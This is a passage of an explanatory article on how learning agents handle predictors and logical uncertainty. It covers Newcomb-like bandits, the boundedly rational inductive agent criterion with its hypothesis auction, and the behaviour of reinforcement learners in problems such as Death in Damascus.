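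Defenders of causal decision theory can deny that such prediction is possible or relevant, accept the loss, or modify the theory. The buyer might protect themselves by choosing with a hidden coin toss, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who sees that the buyer is tossing a coin could empty both boxes.

### A digit of π that nobody can compute

An informed agent's knowledge can also be consistent but impossible for any learner to acquire. Suppose the first arm's reward is the 10^100th binary digit of π and the second arm's reward is 0.6. The learner and the informed agent both know this rule, and the learner lacks only the computing power to work out the digit.

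If the bet is repeated with a different remote digit each round, and half the digits are 1, the informed agent averages 0.8 by choosing the first arm exactly when it pays 1. A learner that can't predict the digits does best by always choosing the arm that pays 0.6. Its regret grows in proportion to T, reaching 2,000 after 10,000 rounds.

The first section ruled out comparing the learner with agents that foresee independent draws, because falling short of them reflects chance. The digits of π involve no chance, so anyone who knows the rule and can reason without limit knows every reward. Bayesian decision theory assumes such unlimited reasoning, and the only guidance it provides here is to calculate the digit. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements logical uncertainty.

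Comparing the learner only with strategies it could run would lower the benchmark to 0.6. This deals with π but not with the Newcomb variant, where the benchmark still holds the prediction fixed.

### Testing promises instead of measuring regret

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a criterion that uses only the rewards a learner actually receives. In each round the learner chooses an arm and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all methods that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an arm and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two requirements:

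- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. On those tests, the total of reward minus promise must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

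Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and no hypothesis can give a higher estimate than an agent that always estimates 1.

Together they determine how a deterministic agent behaves in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One hypothesis always recommends the first arm and promises 1/2. The first arm always yields exactly 1/2, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimate must eventually stay at 1/2 or above. To avoid overestimating, the agent must receive at least 1/2 per round on average. A deterministic agent gets nothing from the second arm, so it has to choose the first in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Its regret approaches 1/2 per round, even though no deterministic agent can average a higher reward.

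In the Newcomb variant, a deterministic agent that tests the first arm has p = 1 in that round and receives 3/4. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 3/4 for that arm is therefore accurate, and the agent learns to get at least that much. This works only because the environment can predict the test. If the agent decided when to test by flipping a coin hidden from the environment, p would be small, and the first arm would give little more than 1/4.

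The promises prevent unfair comparisons. Suppose each round offers several known sums of money. One hypothesis always takes the largest, and another takes the smallest sum above 1/2, or the largest if none is above 1/2. If the agent tests the first mainly in rounds with small sums, the second may have the higher average, much as message A misleadingly led in the advertising example. But the first hypothesis can promise the largest sum each time and always deliver it, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

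### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by giving each hypothesis an account of virtual money, which starts at zero. Each round then works as follows:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole account if that is less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
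4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

In their example, the allowance of the i-th hypothesis in round n is 1/(n·i²). Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but all the hypotheses together receive only about 16 over the first 10,000 rounds.

No account can go below zero, so the winning bids can't add up to more than the rewards plus the allowances. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent's estimates therefore exceed its rewards by at most 16 in total, or an average of 0.0016 per round. This proves the first requirement. For the second, a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have less than 1 in its account, so it has lost nearly all its allowance because rewards fell short of its promises.

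In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis might recommend the second arm and promise 1. Once the hypothesis for the first arm can afford to bid 1/2, the second-arm hypothesis needs at least 1/2 to win, and it loses its whole account whenever it wins. Even the hypothesis with the largest allowance receives only about 9.8 over 10,000 rounds, so it can win at most 19 times from then on.

### Guarantees for safe and unpredictable payoffs

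Suppose that in each round some option guarantees at least a known amount, and the agent can identify that option with little computation. Then the agent's average reward will, in the long run, be at least the average of those amounts. The agent therefore can't keep losing money to someone whose offers it could have declined.

A similar guarantee covers unpredictable payoffs. Suppose an option's payoffs average μ, and no sufficiently efficient rule can pick out rounds in advance that have a different average. The agent then learns to earn at least μ. In the paper's version of the π bet, the option in round t pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which is past the 10^100th digit by round 333. If the digits are unpredictable in this sense, a hypothesis that promises 0.49 for them will earn more than it promises in the long run. The agent therefore learns to take the digit when the alternative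 pays less than 1/2 and the alternative when it pays more.

The result also holds for truly random payoffs. In the example with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent comes to earn at least 0.6 per round, so its regret is sublinear.

### Slow learning and other limits

These guarantees don't specify how long learning takes. Suppose a hypothesis early in the list promises 0.5 and always delivers it, while a better one promises 0.6. The better one can't win until its account exceeds 0.5. With the allowance above, this takes about 150,000 rounds if the better hypothesis is fifth in the list and about 3 × 10²¹ if it is tenth.

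If the designer chooses a more generous allowance of 1/(√n·i²), the tenth hypothesis can win after about 660 rounds. But the total allowance over 10,000 rounds rises from 16 to about 327, which can let bad hypotheses cause more bad choices. Oesterheld described the same trade-off to Filan.

The agent also tries to maximize only the current round's reward. It would accept a high reward now even if this reduced its rewards for the next 1,000 rounds. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could instead bid on discounted future rewards, but he had not worked this out in detail. A good long-term plan would then have to allow for a bad hypothesis winning control halfway through. Because the agent never stops testing hypotheses, it will eventually follow even a disastrous recommendation, which could lead it into a trap.

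The auction needs more computing time than its hypotheses, but the extra factor can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The paper proves that some extra time is necessary. Without it, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different arm and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never choose the recommended arm, so it could never test the hypothesis.

The criterion also permits very different outcomes when two BRIAs play a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Learners that minimise regret end up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two BRIAs can come to cooperate, but can also approach any other pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice. In Oesterheld's experiments, he told Filan, agents with fairly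 simple hypotheses generally learned to defect.

### What value-based learners converge to

Most reinforcement learning systems were not designed for environments that contain predictors. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied a standard kind of system that estimates each action's value from experience and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is optimal given the predictions the policy brings about.

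In this version of Newcomb's problem, the first arm pays 10 with probability p and otherwise 0, where p is the learner's probability of choosing that arm. The second arm always pays 5 more than the first. At any fixed p, the learner finds that the second arm is better, so the only ratifiable policy is p = 0. A learner that converges therefore earns 5 per round, while a policy of p = 1 would earn 10.

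Bell and colleagues see a similar problem in traffic. If a self-driving car drove carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and careful driving might get better results. But if they know that the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it, so the experiment would overstate the benefits of always driving carefully.

Some learners never converge. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where it expects to find the traveller. The reward is 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting it. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which gives an average reward of 5. An ε-greedy learner whose exploration fades away can't converge to this policy, because it nearly always chooses whichever city currently looks better. Death can predict that choice, so the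 learner's average reward goes to zero.

A softmax learner, which gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates, can do better. In simulations of a version of the problem with unequal payoffs, it reliably found the optimal mixture if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges.

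### Choosing whole policies

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues report earlier results that learners that do this converge to the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider, but it was unclear how practical this would be in larger problems. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent must take its own behaviour into account to do well on average across environments that simulate it. They propose measuring this ability with a set of such environments.

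In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies by their lowest expected reward, as in Kosoy's imprecise models. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor's accuracy α ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Compared with always taking both boxes, always taking only the opaque box raises its expected contents by 10(2α − 1) dollars but gives up the $1. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and in simulations the agent switched from two boxes to one at that accuracy.

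The agent had nothing to learn in this test, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear in T.
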